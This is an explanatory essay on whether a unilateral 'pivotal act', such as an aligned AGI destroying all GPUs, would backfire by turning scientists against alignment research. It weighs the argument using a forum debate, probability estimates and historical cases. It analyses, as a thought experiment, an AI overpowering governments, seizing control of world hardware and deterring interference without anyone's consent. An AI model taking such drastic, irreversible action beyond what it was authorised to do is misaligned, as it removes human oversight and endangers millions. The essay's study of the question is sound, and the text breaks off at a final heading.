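# Would a unilateral pivotal act against unsafe AGI backfire by destroying scientific support for alignment research?

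## What is a pivotal act, and why would anyone consider one?

In writing on AI risk, a pivotal act is a single intervention by one agent that keeps anyone from building a world-destroying AI for a long time. The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. In June 2022, a critic on the forum LessWrong argued that such an act would backfire if one group carried it out alone, because scientists would turn against the group and its field of research. Both sides discussed the act only as a thought experiment.

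Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Alignment research aims to make advanced AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, without catastrophic side effects. The acute risk period is the time when some project could build an AGI that destroys the world and nothing reliably prevents it. A pivotal act is an action meant to end that period. It is unilateral if one group does it without the consent of governments, other developers or the public.

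### Why one careful developer is not enough

Yudkowsky laid out the reasoning in June 2022, in a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. He argued that the technology will spread because graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI systems, are everywhere, and researchers keep improving their algorithms and publishing them. He estimated roughly that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, followed by weaker and weaker actors. If the strongest developers all hold back, they only postpone the danger, unless hardware and software progress both stop worldwide. He mentioned that exception only in passing, but bringing about such a halt has since become MIRI's programme.

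A careful developer who builds an AI too weak to do any harm doesn't protect anyone from a competitor who catches up six months later with a stronger one. Yudkowsky compares the weak AI to a sponge, which is safe but can't stop the competitor. He thinks one failure is enough, because he expects a sufficiently capable AI to overpower humanity and leave no second attempt.

The number of developers therefore matters as much as the care each one takes. If six projects each carried an independent 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 47 per cent, and with twenty projects it would be about 88 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, and Yudkowsky thinks the risk per project is far higher. So somebody has to stop the others, and on his account only a developer that already has an AGI could do this, acting while few others have one.

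The figures of two years and five actors are guesses, but the argument would still hold if the technology spread more slowly. Its weaker premise is that a single unsafe system is enough to cause a catastrophe. Governments and large companies will probably keep a lead over latecomers, and they might use their own, stronger AI systems to detect a rogue system and deny it resources. States have also kept the number of nuclear powers below ten, so a dangerous technology does not have to reach everyone. A defender of the argument can reply that the protecting AI must itself be both very powerful and aligned, and that permanently monitoring AI projects worldwide would be close to a pivotal act. This reply has some merit, but a defender who makes it accepts that the protector could be a coalition of governments.

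### How much an act must achieve

*Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky helped to found, strictly defines pivotal acts as actions that "make a large positive difference a billion years later". Arbital calls this a guarded term, meaning one that people will be tempted to stretch. The definition rules out indirect arguments for relevance that researchers may want to make when their projects turn out not to reduce the danger much, such as that a project advances mathematics and mathematics helps alignment.

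Arbital illustrates the threshold for a pivotal act with a deck of cards. The aces are superintelligences, meaning AIs far beyond human ability. An ace is red if it turns out well for humanity and black if it does not. Someone keeps dealing until an ace comes up. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10 per cent red to 90 per cent red is pivotal. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent is highly desirable but not pivotal, and one that slows the dealing by 1 per cent is neither. Curing cancer, proving the Riemann hypothesis and making a billion dollars do not meet this standard.

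Arbital's examples are more varied than the phrase "stopping everyone else" suggests. One is to enhance human intelligence until the best enhanced people are clearly smarter than anyone alive today. Another is an AI that copies fifty human researchers into software and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. The researchers might still fail to save the world, but their work would change what success depends on. Arbital treats a world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies as a borderline case. The definition doesn't require force, secrecy, or acting alone. The dispute of June 2022 concerns a narrower kind of act, in which one group, without asking the others, prevents them all from building AGI.

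Some people in the field think the concept itself is misleading. Engineers make a nuclear power plant safe by adding many layers of defence, so that a failure in one place does not spread, rather than through one decisive intervention. On this view, talk of pivotal acts imposes a sharp division on a continuous range of actions and encourages people to look for heroic ones. Andrew Critch's rival notion of a "pivotal process", in which many institutions reach the same result through many acts, reflects a similar concern. The usual reply is that AGI is a new kind of event, for which general maxims about complex systems are of little use, and that many modest improvements may never be enough to end the acute risk period. It is fair to demand that a plan end that period, but the reply gives no reason to think that one big act would do so better than several smaller ones.

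### Why there is supposed to be no weak pivotal act

An obvious hope is to find an act that an AI could perform while still too limited to be dangerous. Yudkowsky calls this a weak pivotal act and claims that none exists.

Yudkowsky argues that people cannot stop every dangerous project without AGI, because they face other actors of roughly equal ability who do not want to be stopped. The developers must therefore rely on a system that finds and executes plans they could not have found themselves, and they cannot count on such a system being too weak to be dangerous. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear core, which stays safe only as long as its operators actively maintain the properties that make it safe. The developers also could not train the system by trial and error on the real task, since the rest of the world would notice the first attempt.

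One example he considers too weak is an AI that improves public debate by posting scientifically literate arguments on social media. It might do some good, but it would not stop a large company from destroying the world six months later, or an open-source group from doing so a year later.

This argument is partly a deduction and partly a report that people have looked for a weak pivotal act and found none, so it falls short of proof. The deduction also assumes that the other actors are opponents. A modestly capable AI that helped governments verify each other's compliance with a ban could be very useful if those governments wanted the ban, but useless otherwise. The argument therefore supports only the claim that no weak act is available to a group that has to overcome everyone else's resistance.

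### "Burn all GPUs"

The example "burn all GPUs" made the idea notorious. It means destroying all the chips on which anyone could train a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky has said repeatedly that he does not advocate this. He uses it to indicate how powerful an AI would have to be to prevent others from destroying the world, and describes it as a mild overestimate. He overestimates deliberately, because if destroying the chips were the least demanding act that worked, it would be the right answer and he could not disown it.

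His technical reason for disowning it is that the AI would have to act across the entire open surface of the Earth without harming people or vital infrastructure. That would make it harder to align than an AI built for the easiest pivotal act he can think of. He has not said publicly what that act is. He says all the known candidates are outside what people will discuss politely, so he chose one that he could honestly disclaim. Because nobody will describe the act, outsiders can't judge how the world would react to it.

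The example can also be used to test research proposals. The inventor of an alignment method can be asked whether it would work on a system powerful enough to shut down all the world's GPUs. Often they have to admit either that a system using the method could not do anything that large or that the method would no longer keep such a powerful system safe.

### The day after

Destroying hardware once would not qualify as a pivotal act, because manufacturers would build new chips and the algorithms would survive. AGI development would only slow down for a while.

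A questioner on LessWrong also objected to Yudkowsky that, unless a major government or a coalition backed the team, the nearest authority would arrest its members as soon as they acted, seize the AI and use it for other purposes. Yudkowsky answered that the difficulty of a pivotal act includes everything the group has to do, before or after, to carry it out and keep the result from collapsing immediately. He thought an AI capable of the act could probably also deter interference, but he admitted that he did not see how anyone would realistically reach that position, even if alignment were solved. He expected that no owner of a leading laboratory, and no government that hosts one, would knowingly go along. Even so, he found it much easier to imagine the head of a laboratory forming a closed team, or making an emergency pact with a small state, than to imagine anyone safely aligning the AI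 that carried out the act. The questioner doubted that a small state's backing would be enough, since every major power would be tempted to take the AGI from it.

This condition makes the idea more coherent and much more demanding. If a group acts and then loses control to the police, it has not performed a pivotal act, even a failed one. The condition explicitly covers only arrest, confiscation and collapse. Whether the group also needs the goodwill of other scientists depends on what it still has to do afterwards, and the argument that the act would backfire starts with that question.

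### Emergency first, alignment later

In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) explained the intended order of work by reasoning backwards from a good long-run future. It argued that such a future requires careful decisions about what to aim for, which in turn require a stable period in which people can improve their judgement and solve "the full alignment problem for fully autonomous AGI systems". It said the acute risk period must end first, because it expects irreversible choices made under severe time pressure to go catastrophically wrong.

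Ending the acute risk period requires a sufficiently powerful technology, which MIRI thought would most likely come from an AGI restricted to a small set of concrete science and engineering tasks. It called this a "minimal aligned AGI", and later added a note to clarify that "minimal" describes the system's capabilities, not how well it is aligned. Each extra capability makes alignment harder, so the developers should build in no more than the task needs.

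This first system would also not need to be fully aligned. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that he would accept an AGI that could carry out a pivotal task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, though he regards even that as far beyond present techniques. The rest of the alignment problem, including how to build an AI that could safely run without human direction, would wait until nobody was racing to build AGI.

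MIRI thought that a project could do the first part only if it had a technological lead large enough to spend time on safety, a detailed understanding of how its own system reasons, strong security, trustworthy leadership and research that it kept closed to outsiders. MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all these conditions. It set no condition on size, and thought that AGI might come from anything between a small start-up and a large multinational collaboration. Under this plan, a closed and exceptionally competent team would handle the emergency, but who would do the longer research afterwards is left open. It could be the same team or the world's scientists at large, and a backlash would have quite different consequences in each case.

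### Where the proponents stand now

MIRI began in 2000, under another name, to build a benevolent superintelligence itself. By 2017 it had narrowed its goal to an AGI for specific tasks. According to the LessWrong post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, discussion of the term "pivotal act" picked up around 2020, then grew quickly, mostly among people who had learned the term from context, after MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021. The term originally covered disasters as well as successes, but in late 2021 Arbital's editors narrowed it to good events.

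MIRI changed course in 2023. Its new chief executive explained in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that the release of ChatGPT had made governments and the public more willing to discuss extinction. The organisation now puts policy and communications ahead of research, and seeks an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans. It still aims to end the acute risk period, but now wants governments to do so by agreement, without waiting for an aligned AGI. The second half of the plan has also changed. According to a footnote in the update, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who then led MIRI with him, think humanity should first enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the resulting smarter people.

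Yudkowsky has since told the New York Times that he would call his book on the subject a success if it helped to bring about an effective international treaty shutting AI down, and that anything less would be a consolation prize (The Decoder, *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” researchers warn*). *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, April 2026), his most direct statement on acting outside the law, argues that stopping one executive, researcher or company would save nobody, because competitors would buy the chips and carry on. He writes that shutting down 5 per cent of AI research would make everyone die slightly later rather than reduce the deaths by 5 per cent. In his view, only a rule that applies everywhere, backed by state force that people can predict and avoid, could work.

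That essay does not use the term "pivotal act", and it does not quite retract the idea. Its argument is limited to what people can do with present means, which he already thought were not enough in 2022, so it does not apply to an aligned AGI that could stop every project at once. But he no longer recommends that anyone try to build one for that purpose.

MIRI's draft treaty shows how the replacement would work. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft explains that Article I bars signatories from developing artificial superintelligence or permitting others within their jurisdiction to work toward it. Article XII acknowledges states' right to conduct narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing it, if other methods have failed. States could still use coercion, but under rules announced beforehand. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its work on AI governance also describes a future in which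 the United States races to build superintelligence and then controls AI development worldwide. Of its four scenarios, this is the closest to the old idea of a pivotal act, with a national government as the one actor.

MIRI (2026) repeated in May that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone, anywhere builds a superhuman AI with present methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) judge in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the agreement would be technically sufficient if states implemented it today, though advances in AI could weaken it. They concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

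## How does the argument that it would backfire run?

Chris van Merwijk, an alignment researcher, made the argument in the comments under *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), which lists reasons to expect catastrophe and uses "burn all GPUs" as its example of a pivotal act. He first raised a quite different objection. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI and defended Yudkowsky's position, answered it, and van Merwijk then turned to how scientists would react.

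### The exchange

Van Merwijk first complained that burning all GPUs was too weak to count as a pivotal act. He argued that unless attitudes had changed drastically, people would regard it as an extreme act of terrorism. The authorities would jail the group, manufacturers would rebuild the chips, and AI developers would carry on as planned. Meanwhile there would probably be "an extreme taboo on anything AI safety related". He was assuming that law enforcement would find out who had done it.

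Bensinger cited Yudkowsky's condition that a pivotal act includes dealing with the reaction to it. If a small state such as Iceland attempted one, he said, it would need to stop other countries from bombing its AGI project and keep destroying new chips until humanity had worked out what to do next. Van Merwijk objected that a team in jail could not control any of this. Bensinger replied that in that case the attempt had failed and the world was back where it started. He thought Iceland was unlikely to recover from losing its AGI or its researchers.

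Van Merwijk admitted that he had overlooked the condition, but once he took it into account, the plan seemed to require escalating a conflict with all the major military powers and winning it. He then mentioned scientists for the first time, saying that one possible outcome was that intellectual opinion around the world would turn against the group, which would lose many people who could have helped with further alignment research. He suspected that the plan either required so much that it amounted to solving the entire alignment problem, or was still not enough.

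Bensinger thought this claim was far too strong, because he expected the full problem to take centuries of thinking time. His example of the full problem was coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea of an AI that does what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. He thought stopping chip production and protecting one team would be a much simpler engineering task. He also found it plausible that the whole world would give way to an overwhelming display of force for ten years or so, though he said he would feel better about a plan that did not rely on this.

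Van Merwijk explained that he wanted something more modest than coherent extrapolated volition. He had in mind a permanent AI security service that would protect the world from misaligned AI and leave people to work out the rest. He suspected that anyone who could safely burn all the GPUs could build such a service almost immediately. Bensinger disagreed. He expected the first aligned AGIs to be barely able to perform a few limited tasks safely, and he thought even six months of extra work could turn success into failure.

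Van Merwijk then gave two reasons for thinking the act would be harder than Bensinger thought. The first concerned human modelling, which is an AI's ability to represent and predict what people believe, want and will do. He did not see how an AI could protect the team from a hostile government without a good deal of this ability, but Bensinger wanted to be able to rely on the AI lacking it as a safety precaution.

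The second reason was that scientists around the world might turn against the group and come to regard all ideas about alignment as "megalomaniacal crackpottery". Part of the team might feel the same way afterwards. That would leave a handful of people working on alignment with the world against them. They would have lost the chance of outside collaboration more or less permanently, and they would probably fail. Van Merwijk thought this effect alone could make the whole plan "predictably backfire". It seemed "almost inevitable" to him unless the group used so much secrecy and propaganda that its AI would have to model humans anyway.

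Bensinger answered that once the acute risk period was over, humanity could safely spend twenty or even a hundred years arguing about whether the act had been proper. He also thought that a team out of reach, such as on the Moon, could manage without an AI that models humans.

Van Merwijk partly conceded the point about human modelling. He agreed that the act as Bensinger described it might be significantly easier than building a permanent defence, but he doubted that the team could do it without whole brain emulation, meaning human minds copied into software. He conceded nothing on public opinion, the point that matters most for the backfire argument, but promised to respond later. As of December 2024, he had not done so in that thread.

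He twice reminded readers that neither of them was seriously proposing the act, and said he would not support it unless it was legal.

### Six steps

Van Merwijk put his case in a single short paragraph, mostly as a "what if" question. It contains several separate claims, each of which could be false even if the earlier ones are true. Written out, with each step assuming the ones before it, the argument runs:

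1. Outsiders establish which group carried out the act.
2. Scientists condemn the group.
3. Their condemnation spreads from the group to alignment research as a subject.
4. Outside researchers stay away for as long as their help matters.
5. The team fails to solve alignment alone.
6. The world ends up no safer than it would have been without the act.

Van Merwijk said in his opening comment, and again in his reply about Iceland, that he was assuming law enforcement would find out who had carried out the act. When he later gave the full argument, he took this for granted.

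He also conflated condemnation of the group with condemnation of its subject in one sentence. People who despise what a group did may still think its field worth studying, and some may think it more urgent than before. Universities and rival laboratories could refuse to work with the group but carry on with alignment research themselves. The backfire argument holds only if people avoid the whole subject.

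How much a boycott by outside researchers would harm the project depends on how long the team has to finish its work. If the team has only five years, a ten-year boycott deprives it of help throughout, but if it has fifty, it can still do most of the work after the boycott ends. Van Merwijk called the loss semi-permanent but did not say how long it would last.

If the team failed alone, the backlash would be the cause only if outside researchers' help would have made the difference, and not if the problem were so hard that the team would have failed even with the world's scientists on its side. Defections from the team could also contribute to its failure, since they would leave fewer people to do the work. Bensinger's own estimate of centuries of thinking time gives some support to van Merwijk's claim that the team would fail alone, because a handful of people would need either a very long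 time or some way of thinking much faster.

Van Merwijk went from the team's failure to the conclusion that the plan would backfire without stating the last step that connects them. But a plan can fail to reach its final goal and still leave the world better off. For example, a group that ended the acute risk period but never solved the full alignment problem might still have prevented a catastrophe.

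Whether the act backfires therefore depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving AGI if nobody acts. The group acts, the backlash is as bad as van Merwijk fears, and the team makes no progress. But the halt in AGI development gives other people time to take up the problem, which raises humanity's chance of survival to 30 per cent. The act has tripled that chance despite the backlash. If the chance without the act had been 70 per cent, the same act with the same aftermath would have cut it by more than half.

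The more dangerous someone thinks the world is without a pivotal act, the harder it is to convince them that the act would backfire. Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that humanity is not on course to get an AGI that would leave any survivors, so almost any lasting delay looks like an improvement to him. Van Merwijk gave no estimate of his own in the exchange.

The last step could work even for a pessimist. The halt might end before alignment was solved, and developers who had learned to despise alignment research would then start building AGI again. Or the isolated team, short of help and under pressure, might gamble on a more powerful AGI that it could not control. The first possibility fits van Merwijk's earlier view in the thread that victory meant a permanent defence against misaligned AI, and that once people had it, working out what humanity wants was "a luxury problem". On this reading,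 which is probably the best version of his argument, the backlash is fatal if it stops the team from turning a temporary halt into a permanent defence. But this requires the halt to be temporary, and Bensinger had defined the act so that the group could keep the halt going for as long as it needed.

### How sure would one have to be?

The probability that all six steps happen is the product of their probabilities, each estimated assuming the earlier steps have happened. The figures below are only illustrative and give every step the same probability. The middle column covers the first four steps, from the identification of the group to the lasting absence of outside researchers.

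| Probability of each step | Lasting backlash (four steps) | Whole argument (six steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Someone who gives each step a probability of 0.8 should still think the whole argument has about a three in four chance of failing. At 0.95 per step, the probability that the whole argument holds is only about 0.74. To be 90 per cent confident that the act would backfire in this way, someone would need to be about 98 per cent confident of each step.

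Van Merwijk's two phrases cover different steps. He called the backlash, which covers the first four, "almost inevitable". If that means a probability of at least 0.9, each of the four needs about 0.97. That is high for a forecast of how scientists would react to an unprecedented event, but it isn't absurd for an act that most people would regard as terrorism. "Predictably backfire" covers all six steps and is much harder to justify. Van Merwijk himself wrote only that the team would "probably" fail. If "probably" means 0.75, the probability of the whole argument cannot exceed 0.75. With a probability of 0.9 for the backlash, it falls to about 0.68, before allowing for any doubt about whether the world would be less safe. However, he wrote that the effect *could* be enough to make the plan predictably backfire, which is more cautious than saying that it would.

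This kind of calculation can also mislead in the other direction. Almost any argument looks weak if it is split into enough steps and each is given a probability of 0.8. People also tend to forget that each estimate should assume the earlier steps have happened. If scientists already regard the whole subject as crackpottery, few of them will volunteer to work on it the following year, almost certainly, so 0.8 is too low for that step, at least in the short run. The table shows how much confidence van Merwijk's words require, but it doesn't estimate the actual probabilities.

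The six steps also describe only one way the act could backfire. Governments might ban alignment research even if scientists still wanted to do it, or the team might break up over what it had done even if its reputation with outsiders was intact. The total chance of backfiring is therefore at least as high as the chance that all six steps hold, and possibly much higher.

The argument also doesn't have to be nearly certain to matter. For someone who thinks humanity will probably be fine without a pivotal act, a one in four chance of making things worse is a good reason to refuse. It would hardly move Yudkowsky, who considers the alternative worse. Van Merwijk could have more easily defended the weaker claim that the backlash would be a serious drawback, which would still have been a reason to look for another plan.

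### Two other objections

The backfire argument concerns a group that has stopped everyone else from building AGI and remains free to work, but fails anyway because nobody will work with it. This is different from the objection that the act would fail militarily. If a government arrests the team or seizes its AGI, scientists' opinions no longer affect the outcome.

Van Merwijk's opening comment combined the two, with the group in prison, the chip factories running again, and AI safety in disgrace. That world is plainly no safer than before and probably worse off, so the last of the six steps needs no further defence. When Bensinger insisted that a real pivotal act includes surviving the reaction, van Merwijk still predicted disgrace but had to stop assuming that AI development would resume. This made his argument harder to defend, because the disgraced group would now have achieved something.

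A group planning a unilateral pivotal act could not know whether it would succeed, so it would also have to weigh the danger of failure. That danger is a strong reason not to try, but it is separate from the claim that even a successful act would defeat its own purpose.

The other objection is that the act would be wrong in itself. Commenter Daphne_W raised it elsewhere in the comments on *AGI Ruin*, estimating that destroying all hardware capable of running AGI would disrupt the world economy for years and cause tens of millions of deaths. Yudkowsky answered that he would do something "hugely awful" only if it would actually save the world, and that no such option would ever be available to him. Another commenter, Vaniver, doubted that the toll would be so high, arguing that most industries depend on ordinary processors rather than GPUs and that hospitals would still have power. Daphne_W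 still did not trust anyone who reserves the right to judge when such an act is justified, and asked what checks would apply if Yudkowsky's reasoning went wrong.

This objection does not depend on what happens to alignment research. If killing millions of people is wrong whatever the benefit, it is wrong even if scientists approve and the field flourishes. Bensinger, on the other hand, argued that preventing the destruction of the world is the prosocial thing to do, and that the people "going rogue" are those who build AGI without a plan for avoiding catastrophe. Van Merwijk withdrew the word "rogue", which he had used to mean only that the group would act independently of established authority. Even if Bensinger is right about the ethics, scientists might disagree with him, and the backlash depends on what they believe.

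The two objections are connected in practice, because scientists would condemn the group largely for the harm it had done, so a less destructive act should provoke a weaker backlash. One commenter proposed using AGI to run thousands of fast copies of the best human thinkers, who could monitor AI projects worldwide and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. Evan R. Murphy, another commenter, preferred this to burning all GPUs as the standard example of a pivotal act, though he wondered whether it merely hid the destructive details by leaving them for the copies to decide. Van Merwijk's prediction of an almost inevitable backlash is much less convincing for an act like this, at least until the copies start to intervene.

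## Do scientists turn against a whole field when one group acts alone?

Van Merwijk predicted that scientists would condemn the group, come to despise its subject and avoid it. Nobody has carried out a pivotal act, so the evidence has to come from several other sciences in which a small group did something drastic without its colleagues' agreement, and from psychologists' studies of what happens to a cause when some of its supporters take extreme action.

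### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. He had secretly used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disable a gene that helps HIV enter human cells, because their father carried the virus. The girls did not need the procedure. *The trust game* (Braun and Meacham, 2019) points out that doctors can prevent transmission from father to child by simpler means, such as washing the sperm. Most scientific bodies had agreed that nobody should yet make babies from edited embryos.

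Scientists, ethicists and officials around the world condemned He Jiankui almost unanimously, as did his own university, and a court later sent him to prison for three years. Braun and Meacham quote a statement by 122 Chinese scientists, who called the experiment a major blow to the image of Chinese life sciences and unfair to honest colleagues. The signatories evidently feared that the blame would spread to them.

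Most of gene editing kept scientists' support after the birth of the first gene-edited babies was announced in 2018. A summit on genome editing opened in Hong Kong within days. Its organisers judged that clinical trials of heritable editing, which makes changes that descendants inherit, were still too risky. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* recounts that they also said it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards such trials. In 2019 a group of prominent scientists, including the CRISPR pioneers Zhang Feng and Emmanuelle Charpentier, called for a moratorium on heritable editing but continued to support laboratory research on embryos and the editing of patients' ordinary body cells. Charpentier shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR the next year, and in late 2023 British and American regulators approved the first CRISPR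 therapy, for inherited blood disorders.

Laboratory work on embryos also continued. *Technical Problems and Ethical Concerns Regarding Gene Editing in Human Germlines* reports that at least eleven countries allow embryo editing for purposes other than reproduction and nineteen ban trials on embryos. It also describes an Oxford team presenting such research at a fertility congress in 2023. According to WYSU's *The quest to create gene-edited babies gets a reboot* (2025), mainstream scientific organisations now encourage careful basic research but still warn against making more edited babies.

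Clinical use of heritable editing has hardly advanced. ISCT's *The likely future of heritable human genome editing* (2025), a summary of a talk by the legal scholar Henry Greely, notes that nobody has an active application for a trial in the United States, that funding is restricted, and that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may not even consider an application. In May 2025 three organisations for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). They repeated the call in November, after news of companies trying to commercialise the practice.

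It is hard to say how much of this He caused. *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy* names the scandal as a major cause of the present hesitancy. But Congress first barred the FDA from considering such trials in 2015, three years before the twins were born. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, argue for waiting at least ten more years for three reasons that don't depend on He's experiment: the procedure has little medical use, nobody has shown it to be safe, and the ethical questions remain open.

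The scandal also changed what other people did. Scientists and protesters pressured Denis Rebrikov, a Russian scientist who had planned to edit the same gene, into switching to one that causes deafness. Ruipeng Lei, a bioethicist who advised on the drafting, describes how China rewrote its rules for the ethical review of research on people and set up a national ethics committee in 2020.

Like the group in the thought experiment, He Jiankui acted in secret and defied a consensus. But his experiment was smaller in scale, producing three children and giving him no power over anyone else's research. His critics could also reject one use of the technology and keep the rest. The equivalent for AI would be a taboo on using an aligned AGI to disarm other developers, while work on alignment continued. That would be a much smaller loss than van Merwijk predicted.

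### Iron in the sea and sulphur in the sky

In the summer of 2012 the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation, a company from a fishing village on the Canadian islands of Haida Gwaii, poured 120 tonnes of iron dust into the Pacific. Iron makes plankton bloom, and the company hoped the bloom would feed salmon and absorb carbon dioxide. The villagers had lent it $2.5 million, which it meant to repay by selling carbon credits. According to SciTechDaily, the company used five times as much iron as any earlier experiment and had not shown its data to outside scientists. Researchers worried about side effects, and the Canadian environment ministry opened an investigation.

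A backlash against the company may have prolonged the pause in iron experiments at sea, but it can't have caused the pause, because the experiments stopped before the company acted. Researchers ran thirteen major experiments between 1993 and 2009, and then none. Scientific American's *Can Controversial Ocean Iron Fertilization Save Salmon?* notes that a group of ocean scientists had already called for an end to iron fertilisation in 2009, and Haida Gwaii Observer's *Divided worldviews at play in debate over ocean fertilization* reports that interest in real-world tests had largely faded by 2012.

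Scientists kept studying ocean fertilisation on paper. They published a long review of the earlier experiments in 2018, and the oceanographic institute WHOI lists a 2019 article that argues against commercial fertilisation but for continued research. Some outside researchers studied the event even though they disapproved of it. CPR Survey's *More animal plankton after iron fertilisation?* describes how a marine foundation that happened to be sampling plankton in the area used its samples to study the effects. In 2013 the parties to the London Protocol, a treaty on dumping at sea, adopted an amendment that distinguished the scientists from the company, as it would allow ocean fertilisation only for legitimate research.

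The start-up Make Sunsets did more direct harm to bystanders. In 2022 its two founders released weather balloons carrying sulphur dioxide over the Mexican state of Baja California Sur in an attempt at solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. The company claimed two flights that year and planned at least three more, with between 10 and 500 grams of sulphur in each, according to Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Mexico Bans Solar Geoengineering Experiments*. These amounts are far too small to affect the climate. But the founders had neither permits nor the consent of local communities, and on 13 January 2023 the Mexican government announced that it would allow no solar geoengineering experiments. ETC Group welcomed the decision in *Mexico sets a global precautionary example by stopping solar geoengineering experiments* (2023).

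The announcement applied to both university scientists and the start-up, so an entire field lost access to a country because of a few balloons. Carabajal, in *No governance is governance*, worries that irresponsible acts of this kind could discredit legitimate research. However, she also describes the topic as nascent in Latin America, which suggests that the ban stopped few existing projects. Some specialists hoped the affair would prompt governments to write clear rules for research, as Temple (2023) reported in *What Mexico’s planned geoengineering restrictions mean for the future of the field*. In 2025 a British government agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, committed about £57 million to research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments. It is too early to judge the effects over ten years, but one country's ban did not deter every other government.

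Both groups acted without permission on something everyone shares, as a group carrying out a pivotal act would. Neither came close to changing the world, and neither directly stopped anyone else from working. The Mexican ban also came from a government, while van Merwijk's argument is about scientists.

### Physics after Hiroshima

The atomic bombings of August 1945 fit his prediction worst. A secret team of scientists had built a weapon without consulting the public, and its use killed more than 100,000 people, most of them civilians. Physics nevertheless gained funding and prestige. In 1946 the US Navy began funding university physics on a large scale, and Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission. Within ten years, twelve European states had founded the laboratory CERN, and the United Nations had held a large conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy.

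Many physicists were appalled by what their colleagues' work had done. In June 1945, a committee within the bomb project, led by James Franck, had argued against using the weapon on Japan without warning. That autumn, veterans of the project founded what became the Federation of American Scientists and campaigned for international control of atomic energy. A few left the subject, including Leo Szilard, who moved to biology, and Joseph Rotblat, who had quit the project before the end of the war and took up medical physics. But most of the critics blamed the decision to drop the bomb and thought the danger was a reason for physicists to get involved.

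This precedent offers only limited reassurance about a pivotal act. The physicists worked for a government at war, most Americans approved of the bombings, and much of the later money came from governments that wanted more and better weapons. The precedent also shows that a drastic act can bring a science more money without helping the people who want to make it safe. The scientists' attempt to bring the technology under control, the part of their programme most like alignment research, failed. The United States proposed a plan for international control to the United Nations in 1946, but the Soviet Union opposed it and had tested its own bomb by 1949.

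### A sample nobody picked for its drama

Arguments from cases like these rely on the ones people remember. An unauthorised experiment that colleagues didn't object to leaves little to write about, which makes backlash look more common than it is. But a field that a scandal destroyed may have nobody left to write about it. It is also easy to pick examples to suit a conclusion. A pessimist could have started with the boycott of German scientists after the First World War instead of the physicists of 1945.

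Retractions offer a less selective test, because researchers can collect them without knowing what happened to the field afterwards. In *Retractions*, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014) used an algorithm to match 1,104 retracted biomedical papers with about 60,000 others on closely related topics, then compared the related papers with 110,000 papers from the same journals and years. After a retraction, the related papers lost about 6 per cent of their citations relative to the comparison group, although nobody had accused their authors of anything. The retracted papers lost 69 per cent. The related papers' citation losses grew over time, with no sign of recovery by the end of the data in 2011. New publications in the affected fields also fell, and funding from the US National Institutes of Health fell more sharply.

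Part of this may be sensible caution, since scientists who learn that a result was false should be less keen to build on it. But Azoulay and colleagues also found signs of stigma. Related papers suffered more when the retraction followed fraud than when it followed an honest mistake, even when the retracted result was worthless in either case. Scientists in industry, who have less academic reputation to protect, reacted much less than those at universities. Science 2.0's *Should scientists handle retractions differently?* quotes one of the study's co-authors as saying that fraud accounted for most of the declines in citations and funding.

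So van Merwijk is right that blame can spread to innocent colleagues and last for years, but the effect is small, which supports his opponents. Citations to the related papers fell about a tenth as much as citations to the retracted ones. Even in "hot" fields, where researchers were publishing unusually fast before the scandal, the drop was about 14 per cent. Alignment research would probably count as hot, but a drop of that size would not mean that the world's scientists had abandoned the field.

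The culprits fare far worse. *Financial costs and personal consequences of research misconduct resulting in retracted publications* found that researchers' output fell by a median of 91.8 per cent after the US Office of Research Integrity censured them. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) found that a single retraction cut citations to each of an author's previous papers by an average of 6.9 per cent a year, though this penalty disappeared when the authors had reported the error themselves. A team that had carried out a pivotal act should expect to be treated like the culprits, and its members might become unemployable even as research in their field continued.

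An earlier case, which the study gives as background, did much more damage to the field. In 2005 the South Korean scientist Woo-Suk Hwang claimed to have obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo, and within a year investigators found that the claim was fraudulent. The South Korean government cut back its investment in stem-cell research for five years, and some researchers elsewhere left the area. As in Mexico, a government did the most damage. A ministry can shut down a whole line of research in its country at once, whereas scientists who disapprove of a colleague mostly cite a little less and move to related topics.

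The comparison with retractions is flawed because a retraction usually means that a result is wrong, and a pivotal act would not show that alignment research was wrong. It would suggest that somebody had got a very powerful system to follow instructions. Azoulay and colleagues found no loss to the field when a retraction left the findings intact, as with plagiarism or a publisher's error. That is mildly encouraging, but seizing control of the world's computing hardware is far more serious than plagiarism.

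### What extreme protest does to a cause

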